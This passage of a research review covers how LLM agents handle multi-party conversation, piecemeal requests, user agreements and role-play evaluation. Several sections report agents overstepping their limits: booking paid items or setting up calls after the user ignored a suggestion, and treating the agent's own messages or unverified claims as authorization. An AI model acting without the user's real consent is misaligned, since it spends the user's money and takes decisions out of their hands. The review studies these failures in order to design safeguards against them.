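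The model could name several candidates for the next speaker. Fukuda and colleagues counted its answer as predicting a change of speaker unless it named only the current one. They then scored the next-speaker predictions on the utterances after which the speaker really did change, using

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Recall, R, measures how often the model included the person who actually spoke next. Precision, P, falls when it names people who didn't.

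Twelve people did the same tasks on a smaller sample of 347 utterances from two of the sessions.

| Sample | Who or what made the predictions | Addressee (accuracy) | Turn change (accuracy) | Next speaker (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Simple guess | 47.6% | 63.7% | 25.0 |
| Full | Support vector machine | 56.4% | 66.5% | 40.1 |
| Full | Qwen3-14B, text only | 52.3% | 66.4% | 51.1 |
| Full | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sound and video | 55.7% | 68.3% | 47.7 |
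| Small | Simple guess | 28.4% | 64.6% | 25.0 |
| Small | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sound and video | 61.4% | 69.8% | 57.7 |
| Small | People | 66.6% | 75.0% | 60.1 |

The simple guess is always that the speaker is addressing the group and that a randomly chosen other participant will speak next. On the full sample, Gemini beat this guess by less than five points at predicting turn changes. Fukuda and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on other sessions from the same collection. It identified addressees slightly better than any LLM, using only the current and previous speakers and a few features of the wording, such as whether the speaker said "you".

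Qwen3-14B predicted the next speaker better than people did on the small sample, though it read only text, and Gemini did about as well as people. People were significantly better than both models at the other two tasks. The comparison may underrate people, because the participants were not native English speakers and could see only the current utterance in writing, while the models had the earlier transcript. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

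Addressees are also hard to score because people disagree about them. In *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (Mori, Inoue and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled 3,078 turns from three-person discussions in Japanese. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Mori and colleagues argue that the disagreement may not be simple error, because a speaker can address someone to a greater or lesser degree.

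They therefore estimate a value between 0 and 1 for each of the two listeners. A turn that addresses only one of them is (1, 0), one that addresses both is (1, 1), and one that addresses neither is (0, 0). The closer a turn's values are to one of these points, the more likely an annotator is to choose the corresponding label. These values gave better predictions than yes-or-no labels in models of turn-taking, gaze and short responses such as "uh-huh". Ms Novak's question about holding the room might be around (1, 0.4), since it is mainly for the hotel but partly for her agent, which should stay quiet but note that she wants more time.

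### How much gaze and voice explain

People in a meeting can see whom a speaker is looking at and hear from their voice whether they are about to finish a sentence. Fukuda and colleagues tried to measure how much these cues matter. When they gave Qwen3-14B a text description of where the speaker was looking, its next-speaker score rose from 51.1 to 67.7. Its accuracy on addressees rose only from 52.3% to 55.0%, and its accuracy on turn changes fell slightly.

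Adding a written note of the speaker's gaze raised Gemini's accuracy at identifying addressees from 61.4% to 64.1% on the small sample, even though Gemini already had the video. Evidently, the model was not getting all of the gaze information from the video. The note closed about half the gap between Gemini and people on addressees, and less than a third of the gap on turn changes. These are rough estimates, since a gain of 2.7 points on 347 utterances is only about nine more correct answers.

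The effect of voice is less clear. Removing the sound hardly changed Gemini's results, and removing both sound and video raised its next-speaker score from 57.7 to 64.8. This shows that Gemini made poor use of the recordings. Voices may still help human listeners, but Fukuda and colleagues didn't test people without sound or video, so we don't know how much of people's advantage comes from hearing the speaker.

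The models depended far more on the earlier conversation. Without it, Gemini's accuracy on addressees fell to 38.3% and its next-speaker score to 25.7, about what random guessing would achieve. One or two previous utterances helped Qwen3-14B a great deal, and its results on these two tasks kept improving with up to about 40 utterances. A harness that shortens the transcript too much could therefore make an agent lose track of whom people are talking to.

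Text chats have no gaze or voice, but the software can let writers name the person they are addressing. For an agent like Ms Novak's, this is simpler and probably more reliable than guessing.

### What a builder can check

A builder should first make sure the logs record the true source of each message. The harness has to write these logs, because a model that mistakes its own words for the user's would repeat the mistake in them. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), an analysis of the tool's release notes, recommends recording whether a human was involved, which agent or task forwarded the message and which tool calls followed. It also distinguishes assigning a task from approving an action. In Claude Code, one agent can assign work to another, but its message doesn't count as the user's approval.

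Logs help a builder find errors afterwards. To prevent the worst errors, the harness can ask the user to confirm consequential actions through a channel the model can't write to, such as a button. Dwyer was running Claude Code with its permission checks off, and a prompt before publishing would probably have stopped the article from going out with typos. Confirmation limits the damage whatever the cause. Dwyer thinks advice to restrict the agent's access misses the point, because this bug is different from an ordinary error of judgment. That is a fair point about the cause, but it isn't a reason to skip confirmation. Ms Novak's agent could ask her before it books any room she can't cancel, without asking about every message it sends.

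Rules that depend on what the user asked for give weaker protection. Since June, Claude Code has blocked commands that discard the user's local work unless the user asked for that. Such a rule works only if the software correctly identifies who asked. A newer model won't necessarily help, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify.

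Builders can also swap the speaker labels and see whether the agent's actions change. In the Linden chat, they could run one version in which Ms Novak writes "Go ahead and book it" and another, otherwise identical, in which the hotel writes it. The agent should book the room only when Ms Novak writes the message. Suppose it books the room in 19 of 20 runs when she writes it and in 8 of 20 when the hotel does. The difference is 95% − 40% = 55 percentage points, where a perfect agent would score 100 and one that ignored labels would score 0. Testing only Ms Novak's version would show a 95% success rate and miss the fault. Low scores are plausible, since Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left a model's output unchanged.

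The same method works for addressees. The builder can put the hotel's name before "Can you hold it until six?" in one version and the agent's name in the other, then check that the agent lets the hotel answer when Ms Novak is asking the hotel.

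## Tracking what has been asked and what has been agreed

Besides knowing who sent each message, Ms Novak's agent has to work out how the messages fit together. She might ask for a double room on Friday 12 March, add that she wants breakfast, and, only after seeing an offer, mention that her meeting may move. The agent then has to find a room that fits everything she has said. It also has to remember what she has agreed to. If it offers to book the cheapest room automatically in future and she changes the subject, she hasn't given it permission.

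### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when a user reveals a request gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six kinds of task such as writing Python code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each into short pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation.

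In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60 for a snowball fight. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to get ready, then gives the other facts one at a time. The melting may come last. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will probably be 3 hours, which it then has to correct.

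Each of 15 models received every instruction in three forms: the original, a list of pieces in a single message, and the same pieces spread over several turns. With the list, the models averaged 95% of their scores on the original instructions, so splitting the instructions lost very little information. When the pieces arrived over several turns, the average fell to 61% of the original scores.

The average loss is 39%, according to both the abstract and the results section of the paper, and the results for the individual models average to that too. Only the caption of the opening figure gives 35%. The loss is relative, so a model that scored 90% on the whole instruction would typically score about 55% on the pieces. The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of 28%.

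Stronger models kept no more of their original scores than weaker ones. GPT-4.1 kept 62% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 63%. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they reply, kept 64% and 61%. The number of pieces hardly mattered either. In a smaller test with two of the models, splitting an instruction in two was enough to cause the problem. The test favoured the models in one respect, because they could try several times and a conversation ended as soon as they gave a correct answer.

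### Able to do the task, but not every time

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or just did them less consistently. For the ten scores S on one instruction, they define

aptitude A = P₉₀(S) and unreliability U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S),

where P₉₀ is the 90th percentile, close to the model's best result, and P₁₀ is the 10th percentile, close to its worst. Suppose a model's summaries score between 80 and 90 when it has the whole instruction, and between 35 and 85 when it gets the pieces. Its aptitude has fallen only from about 90 to 85, but its unreliability has risen from about 10 to 50. Across the 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled.

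These measures are less informative for the four tasks in which an answer is either right (100) or wrong (0). A model that succeeds in two of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does one that succeeds in eight. High aptitude on these tasks shows that the model still has the skill, but anyone choosing a model also needs to know how often it succeeds.

Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice didn't solve the problem. At the lowest setting, unreliability fell to about 3 for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-4o-mini when the models received whole instructions, but it stayed around 30 when the instructions came in pieces. A small difference in an early reply probably changes everything that follows.

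Laban and colleagues trace the failures mainly to models answering too soon. The models filled gaps in the request with guesses, then kept building on their earlier answers even after the user supplied facts that contradicted those answers. They also relied too much on the first and last messages and neglected those in between. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The reasoning models' replies were about a third longer, which may explain why reasoning didn't help.

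### Newer models still lose track

Later models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a February 2026 news report, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the report gives the loss relative to the list in a single message, not the original instruction. Relative to that list, the loss in 2025 was about 36%.

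Scores also fall after the opening request in other tests, but the cause is less certain. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns*, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder, and the judge in *ToolTurns* had no access to evidence from earlier requests that a later answer might reuse. Laban's design avoids this problem because the task is the same in every version.

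*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied that design to systems that look up documents before they answer. For some of these systems, much of the loss appeared once the question was split into pieces, even when all the pieces came in one message. A developer whose agent does badly in long conversations should therefore test it with all the pieces listed in one message before concluding that the conversation is the cause.

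### Users who never object

The simulated user in these tests never tells the model it has guessed wrong. If the model answers that Jay needs 3 hours, the user just mentions that snowballs melt. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that this causes much of the failure. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model offers a provisional answer instead of continuing to ask questions, and it may take the user's next message as approval. Lewis's rule of accommodation describes the same pattern between people, where an assumption that nobody challenges usually stands.

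Their remedy puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites the user's request as one complete instruction, and the assistant answers that instead of the conversation. Another model wrote a short list of rules to guide the mediator after comparing failed conversations with the original instructions, using five examples per task. The table gives average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

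| Model | Whole instruction | Pieces over several turns | Pieces, rewritten by the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

Rewriting recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss. Other ways of preserving the conversation helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A summary raised its score only to 54.7%, and Mem0, a memory system that stores facts about the user, raised it to 56.5%.

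Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training can't close the gap on their own, because the user's messages leave out information the model needs. But in their own experiment, the user has revealed every piece by the end of the conversation, and the mediator does well with the same transcript. One of the mediator's rules is to collect details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, so the gain seems to come largely from removing the assistant's earlier guesses, which fits Laban's explanation.

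Training can help too. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to cope with requests that arrive in pieces, and on maths problems this recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance. However, the training made the smallest model worse at problems it received all at once.

The passive users are a weakness in the test, but a developer can't count on users being more active. Ms Novak may not notice that her agent has assumed her dates are fixed, so she may not correct it.

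Laban and colleagues also had the user restate all earlier messages in a final message, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 50.4% to 66.5%. That is less than the mediator achieved on a slightly different version of the same tasks, perhaps because the model's old answers were still in its context. In a real conversation, the harness also can't identify the last message in advance.

It can detect when the agent is about to book something, though. At that point it could give the model a fresh context with a list of Ms Novak's requirements, taken only from her own messages, and have the model check whether the room meets them all.

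### A suggestion the user didn't take up

An agent may understand a request and still be wrong about what the user has agreed to. Common ground includes only what the participants have mutually accepted, so an agent's suggestion doesn't belong there until the user accepts it. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal assistants maintain this distinction over several months, and called this ability grounding awareness.

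In one scenario, a user mentions an invitation from a friend in a painting class. The assistant says it will accept, and adds that from now on it will accept any invitation when the user's calendar is free. Months later, a colleague, Kevin, invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The right response depends on what happened after the assistant suggested accepting all such invitations.

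| What happened earlier | What the assistant should do about Kevin's invitation |
|---|---|
| The user agreed to the arrangement in general | Accept it |
| The user ignored the suggestion and asked how to remove grass stains | Ask the user |
| The user agreed, but later told the assistant to ask before replying | Ask the user |
| The user agreed, but only for friends from the painting class | Ask the user |
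| The assistant never made the suggestion | Ask the user |

Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios like this one and paired each with all five histories, making 800 tests. Half of the scenarios concern preferences, and the rest concern tasks the user might delegate or conventions the user and agent might adopt. Each history consists of 18 conversations over two to five months, with other topics in between. Within a scenario, the final request stays the same and the histories differ only in how the suggestion was made and received, so an agent that tracks agreements should respond to the same request differently depending on the history.

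People given the same decisions agreed with the expected action 88% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether an assistant may act without confirmation if it states its assumptions.

### Why always acting scores zero

An assistant that accepted every invitation would be right whenever the user had agreed, and one that always asked would be right whenever the user hadn't. To avoid rewarding either habit, Chen and colleagues score the accepted and ignored versions of a scenario as a pair. With s = 1 for a correct action and s = 0 for a wrong one, their main measure is

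Sensitivity = average over pairs of s(accepted) × s(ignored).

An agent that always acts or always asks gets one version of every pair wrong, so it scores 0. An agent that acts with probability p each time, whatever the user said, gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p). Its average score is therefore at most 0.25, which it reaches by tossing a coin (p = 0.5).

The table gives the Sensitivity of four models with different sources of information about the past. Mem0, A-Mem, MemOS and LangMem are memory systems that store material from earlier conversations and supply some of it later.

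| What the agent could draw on | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the past | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| The full history | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Mem0 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| A-Mem | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| MemOS | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| LangMem | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Every score, from 0.00 to 0.23, is below what a coin flip would achieve. The agents may still have taken some account of the user's answer. For example, an agent that acted on 90% of accepted suggestions and 75% of ignored ones would score about 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.23. A comparison with agents that had no history is more telling, because adding the full history raised Sensitivity by only 0.03 to 0.07. The models were mostly small and inexpensive, so the largest current models might do much better.

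Remembering what the user said is evidently a different skill. On existing memory tests, MemOS scored 0.75 for keeping up with changed facts, and LangMem scored 0.75 for following changes in a user's preferences. With the same model, Qwen, MemOS had a Sensitivity of 0.11 and LangMem had 0.23.

A similar paired score measures whether agents respect limits on an agreement, and the agents scored between 0.00 and 0.43. In one scenario, the user agreed to video calls, but only with Leah. Given the full history, three of the four agents also set up a video call with the user's editor, Priya, without asking.

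### How a suggestion turns into an instruction

With the full history available, agents were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take an action if they had suggested it and the user had ignored the suggestion than if they had never suggested it. Their own earlier suggestion influenced them much as a user's instruction would. Claude Code made a similar mistake when it asked whether to commit its changes and then treated its own message as the user's answer.

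Storing more of a conversation can make an agent more likely to act on suggestions the user ignored. Chen and colleagues added the assistant's suggestions to the memory systems without recording how the user had responded. Qwen then acted on more of the ignored suggestions with every memory system. The rate rose from 26% to 53% with Mem0 and from 27% to 55% with LangMem. A stored note about accepting invitations on free evenings looks like a standing instruction if it doesn't show that the assistant suggested it and the user never replied.

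In one of these tests, the assistant had suggested booking campsites automatically, and the user had ignored it. Later, a booking required a non-refundable $95 deposit. With MemOS's original memories, the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents all asked before booking. When Chen and colleagues added the old suggestion to memory, all three booked the site. When they also added that the user hadn't accepted it, DeepSeek and Qwen went back to asking, but Gemini still booked.

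The system can lose the user's response when it saves a conversation or when it retrieves the memory later. The response can also be available to the model but have no effect. Chen and colleagues checked which of these stages each error came from.

| Source of information | Lost when saving | Lost when retrieving | Available but not used | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
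| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

LangMem lost most when saving. In one history, the assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors, and the user asked when a passport would expire. LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and had already chosen one. All four agents then bought an author-narrated book without asking the user.

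A-Mem saved the original exchanges, and its stored memories nearly always showed whether the user had agreed. However, the passages it retrieved never included enough to show this, because it retrieves memories that resemble the current request. A reply such as "Perfect, make that the default" has hardly any words in common with an invitation to birthday drinks.

The same faults appeared in Hermes and OpenJarvis, two complete personal agents that manage their own memory. Their Sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.21. When they stored a suggestion that the user had ignored, they recorded it as a fact about the user or as confirmed information 86% to 100% of the time. Even a careful model reading that record later would have trouble telling that the user never agreed.

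### Recording who agreed to what

To test whether a written record keeps agents from losing track of a suggestion's status, Chen and colleagues gave them an accurate list of the assistant's suggestions, then added whether the user had accepted each one. The extra information raised Qwen's Sensitivity from 0.09 to 0.34 and DeepSeek's from 0.07 to 0.41, but Gemini's stayed near zero. In a separate comparison, reasoning raised DeepSeek's score from 0.43 to 0.73 with the status, but only from 0.04 to 0.07 without it.

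A real system has to work out the status for itself. Chen and colleagues built an addition to existing agents, called the Grounding Layer, which does this in three steps:

1. After each conversation, a model updates a ledger of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, whether the user has accepted, limited, revised or rejected it, and the evidence in the conversation.
2. Before any action with consequences, the agent's model finds the relevant entry. Fixed rules then let the action through or require the agent to ask.
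3. If the action passes, the system searches the original conversations for anything the ledger missed, such as a later change of mind.

The layer improved Sensitivity to between 0.36 and 0.56 for both models tested and with every source of information. The rate at which agents acted without permission or outside the agreed limits fell from 22–57% to 8–13%. Since unauthorised actions were now fairly rare, most of the remaining failures were probably unnecessary questions about things the user had already approved.

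It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the ledger. Using MemOS, Chen and colleagues compared the full layer with a version that made the same checks against the original conversations but kept no ledger. For Qwen, the checks alone raised Sensitivity from 0.13 to 0.36, and the ledger added only 0.05, which could be due to chance. For DeepSeek, the checks raised it from 0.21 to 0.27, and the ledger then raised it to 0.44. If the rule check itself breaks down, the action goes ahead. An agent that spends money should probably block the action instead.

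Real users are seldom as clear as those in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues examined 395 suggestions in real conversations with ChatGPT and found that users explicitly accepted only 7% of them and ignored 24%. In 41% of cases, users went along with the suggestion without explicitly accepting it, for example by supplying the next detail. Agents running on DeepSeek-Flash treated this implicit acceptance much like silence. They acted without asking in 31% of tests after either one, compared with 43% after explicit acceptance.

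Suppose Ms Novak's agent says, "I'll reserve this room, and in future I'll book anything under €140 without asking," and she replies, "Send me the address." She has probably accepted the reservation, but her reply is poor evidence that she has accepted the rule. The agent can avoid the ambiguity by asking about the reservation and the rule separately.

### Two players with the same stories

Agents may also have the same information without knowing that they do. The Linden's cancellation terms might be in the contexts of both Ms Novak's agent and the hotel's agent, but neither can see the other's context. To rely on the terms without restating them, each agent would have to work out from the conversation that the other has them too.

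*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tests this kind of inference in a game based on Dixit. Players take turns as the storyteller, who secretly chooses a picture card and gives a clue about it. The others then try to pick that card from a group. The storyteller scores only if some of them find the card and some don't, so the clue can't be too obvious or too obscure. An allusion to a story that only one other player has read can therefore work well. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a card with a turkey and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in a story that only one other player had read.

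Ahuja and colleagues gave the same stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which played against Gemini 2.5 Flash models that didn't have them. The researchers told the two models that they shared the stories in some cases but not others. All players could remember the last three rounds, which gave them a chance to notice that the stories were shared. The researchers then examined the models' reasoning for signs that they knew this.

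| Model | Told about the shared stories? | Clues that used a story | Awareness in its reasoning | Points as storyteller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

The models used the shared stories well when they knew another player had them, but they rarely worked this out for themselves. Gemini's results show that scores alone can mislead. It scored slightly higher when it hadn't been told, which would suggest that it had worked this out, but its reasoning almost never mentioned that another player had the stories. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories in Gemini's context influenced its clues, which happened to suit a player who had read them.

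GPT-5's behavior supports the low figures, although a model might use a fact without writing it in its reasoning text. GPT-5 used the stories in nearly all its clues when it already had the information that another player shared them, but in only a fifth when it had to find this out. It also lost most of its points as storyteller. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. If a developer wants two agents to rely on the same document, it is safer to tell them both that they share it.

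### What a search team believes

An agent that assists a team has to track what each member believes as well as what they have agreed. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) tested this on six recorded conversations between pairs of people. In each pair, a searcher looked for coloured boxes in a building while a director elsewhere gave instructions over an audio link, using an incomplete map.

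After each of 1,142 utterances, three models and two human annotators recorded what both people believed, wanted and had committed themselves to do. In the human notes, something counted as a commitment only if the person explicitly agreed to take a specific action and the conversation showed some sign that they had taken it up. The models and these annotators worked only from the words of the conversation. The researchers checked their notes against another set, made by people who had video from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen.

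Kowalyshyn and Scheutz counted the entries about beliefs and goals that the video-based notes neither confirmed nor contradicted. One such entry said that the searcher now wanted to follow the director's instructions, though nothing had changed at that point. The human notes had 233 of these entries, Gemma's had 446, o3-mini's had 645 and Claude Sonnet 4's had 1,510. But the human notes had more contradictions between the two partners' beliefs than any model's notes did, and about as many omissions as o3-mini's.

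These counts are rough because LLM judges made them, and each model judged its own notes. When the researchers checked one conversation by hand, they found that 73% to 88% of the errors the judges reported in the models' notes were real, but only 52% of those reported in the human notes were. The human notes may therefore be better than the counts suggest. A model that writes more also has more chances to add unsupported details, many of which are harmless.

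Plausible additions are more harmful in a ledger of agreements, where they could give an agent permission it never received. A developer who has a model keep such a ledger can require every accepted arrangement to quote the user's agreement exactly. The harness can then check that the quoted words appear in a message the user sent. This will catch agreements for which no such message exists, though it won't show that the model has understood the quotation correctly.

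## Testing role-play and state tracking

If every room in a test comes with free cancellation, Ms Novak's agent could pass by booking a suitable room each time without ever checking the terms. To find out whether the agent takes the terms into account, a developer needs cases in which the terms change what the agent should do.

### A test of one booking condition

The studies described so far use several methods that a developer can combine into one procedure. For free cancellation, it could go like this:

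1. Decide which part of the role or state matters. Here it is Ms Novak's need for free cancellation, and the mistake to look for is booking a room she can't cancel.
2. Write pairs of conversations that call for different actions. In one version, the hotel offers a double at €135 with breakfast and free cancellation. In the other, the same room at the same price is non-refundable, and nothing else changes. The agent should book only in the first version.
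3. Probe the state in a separate copy of the conversation, for example by asking, "Can Ms Novak cancel this room without paying?" In the original conversation, the question might remind the agent to check.
4. Observe the action. Connect the agent's booking tool to a simulated hotel system and record whether the agent uses it, since an agent can promise to wait and then book anyway.
5. Vary the format and length. Move the terms to an earlier message, reword them, or add 20 messages about parking. Try each change alone and then all of them together.
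6. Have people score a sample of the conversations, and compare their scores with those of the program or LLM judge that scores the rest.

The agent passes only if it acts correctly in both versions of a pair, as with the paired Sensitivity score for agreements. Net use, which measures leaked knowledge, also relies on matched cases.

The probe helps explain a failure. Han and colleagues point out that role-play benchmarks typically detect a mistake without showing whether the model misunderstood its character's limits or understood but ignored them.

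| Answers to the probe | Actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | Books only the cancellable room | No fault found |
| Right in both versions | Books both rooms | The agent can identify the terms but doesn't act on them |
| Wrong in one version | Books both rooms | The agent has misread or lost the terms |
| Wrong in one version | Books only the cancellable room | The question is unclear, or the agent is relying on some other clue |

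A probe is more informative if its correct answer changes during the conversation. In *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play characters in a series of episodes and asked each character who it was, what had happened and how it was related to the others. At first, Hamlet should describe Claudius as his uncle and stepfather. After the ghost's revelation, he should add that Claudius murdered his father.

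Fan and colleagues replaced the names in *Hamlet*. When they restored the original names, a model could answer correctly without seeing the play, presumably because it remembered the plot from training. Using invented facts that differ between the two versions of a test avoids this problem.

The number of pairs matters too. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 20 independent pairs. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, a developer would need about 300 pairs without a failure.

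### From imitation to a consistent plot

Early role-play benchmarks mostly tested how well a model imitated a character. Wang and colleagues describe two from 2024 in their survey. CharacterEval has 1,785 Chinese dialogues with 77 characters from novels and scripts, and scores replies on 13 measures. InCharacter uses interview questions from psychological scales to compare the agent's personality with the character's.

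Neither kind of test shows whether an agent tracks a conversation. Tang and colleagues note that such benchmarks mainly check whether a reply matches the persona, and provide less evidence about whether the character should know what it says. The simulated guest that knew the hotel's lowest price could still score well. An agent that describes itself as stubborn in an interview may still accept the first offer it gets.

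Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, tested consistency instead. They turned the plots of 100 films into interactive stories. The tested model narrates, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is the player, whose character may try to skip ahead or contradict what has happened. Each story has a list of facts and commitments, for example that an alliance must form before the betrayal. After every reply, another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the auditor, looks for contradicted facts, broken commitments and ignored player actions. A confirmed conflict ends the story. Otherwise the auditor updates the facts, and the story continues for up to 100 turns.

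GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its stories were still going after 20 turns. Contradicted facts were the most common fault, occurring in 40% to 68% of stories, depending on the model.

A longer story doesn't necessarily cover more of the plot. GPT-5.2's stories lasted 33 turns on average and covered 10% of the plot, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2's lasted 16 turns and covered 15%. A narrator can avoid contradictions by letting little happen.

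The hostile player explains only part of the difficulty. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted 46 turns on average, compared with 22 with the hostile player, and 19 reached the limit, compared with 3. However, none achieved every goal its plot required.

Ma and colleagues also tried a memory system built on the same model. Broken commitments fell from 26% to 4% of stories, but ignored player actions rose from 13% to 38%, possibly because the system's summaries left out details of the player's actions. A narrator that scores well for keeping to the plot may therefore still ignore the player, and its story may be consistent but dull.

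### Live conversations instead of fixed transcripts

In many role-play tests, every model continues the same prepared transcript, so it has to follow replies it didn't write. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, measured how much those replies matter. They took five real conversations, kept the user's messages and the events, and rewrote the character's earlier lines in two versions, one better and one more generic and repetitive. Four models then wrote the next reply at various points in the conversations.

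On a five-point scale, the models' replies averaged 4.64 after the better lines and 4.30 after the worse ones. The difference was 0.57 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 0.10 for GPT-5.1. A score from a fixed transcript therefore depends partly on who wrote the transcript, and this effect is larger for some models.

Zhu and colleagues' own benchmark, PALATE, uses live conversations. Five volunteers chatted with models and rated the replies, and a separate user simulator was trained on each volunteer's messages. Each simulator then chatted with 16 models playing ten characters, with two conversations per character. An LLM judge scored the results for general quality. It also used rules drawn from each volunteer's ratings to score how much that person would have liked them.

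Four different models ranked first for the five users, and Qwen3-Max, the best for one user, ranked 13th for another. Two models trained specifically for role-play were among the bottom three in overall score.

A high score doesn't show that the real person would enjoy the conversation. Zhu and colleagues tested the judge on pairs of replies that a volunteer had rated differently. The judge chose the reply the volunteer had rated higher 61% of the time with the personal rules. With general rules, the figure was 51%, about the same as guessing. The volunteers haven't rated all 16 models, so nobody knows whether they would rank them in the same order as the judge.

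Results from live tests also depend on the simulated partner. In *PersonaArena* (2026), Qwen3-32B plays every character except the one under test. This gives each tested model the same partner, but the results may not carry over to partners that behave differently.

Both designs are useful for the Linden's booking test. With a fixed transcript, the developer can change only the cancellation terms and attribute any difference in behavior to them. In a live conversation, the developer can see whether the agent ever brings up cancellation on its own.

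### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

Most of these tests rely on an LLM judge. A judge that confuses two characters might blame one for the other's mistake, so *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) tests whether models can identify a speaker. Each item gives the model two consecutive lines of dialogue, the identity of the first speaker and written profiles of several candidates for the second. The model estimates how likely each candidate is to have spoken the second line. The 28,565 items come from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels of knowledge.

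Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 68.8% correct, and most models scored between 40% and 60%. Twenty people averaged 90.8%.

In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, then talks about his suspicions. The other speaker tells Harry he is getting a bit obsessed. Harry is evidently talking to Ron, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 75% and Ron 10%. It relied on the measured tone, which seemed more like Hermione's, and missed a simpler clue in the conversation.

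The models and the people answered different sets of items, so 68.8% and 90.8% aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues discarded every item for which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability above 50%. That left about a quarter of the items, so the models would probably do better on ordinary dialogue. The people answered only 50 items, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues consider this a hard test for people, but items that a model gets wrong may be easy for people.

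Some items also look faulty. One example in the paper lists both Huck Finn and Huckleberry Finn as candidates. Another gives Tywin Lannister as the correct answer, but its explanation supports his son Tyrion.

Training in reasoning helped. QwQ-32B scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, which lacks that training. A few solved examples in the prompt also helped, though the benefit levelled off by the fifth. Voting among several answers from the same model made almost no difference. Further training on role-play data didn't help and sometimes lowered the score. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

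### Judging good role-play

A model that can identify the speaker may still be poor at judging how well a role is played. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of replies and had people choose the better one. GPT-4o matched the human choice on 69.1% of pairs and GPT-5 on 67.6%, where guessing would score 50%. CharacterRM, the model that scores replies in CharacterEval, matched it on 61.1%.

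A judge that Ding and colleagues trained on human rankings reached 88.3%. But the people who ranked its training examples used much the same criteria as those who labelled the test, so it might do less well with people who value other things.

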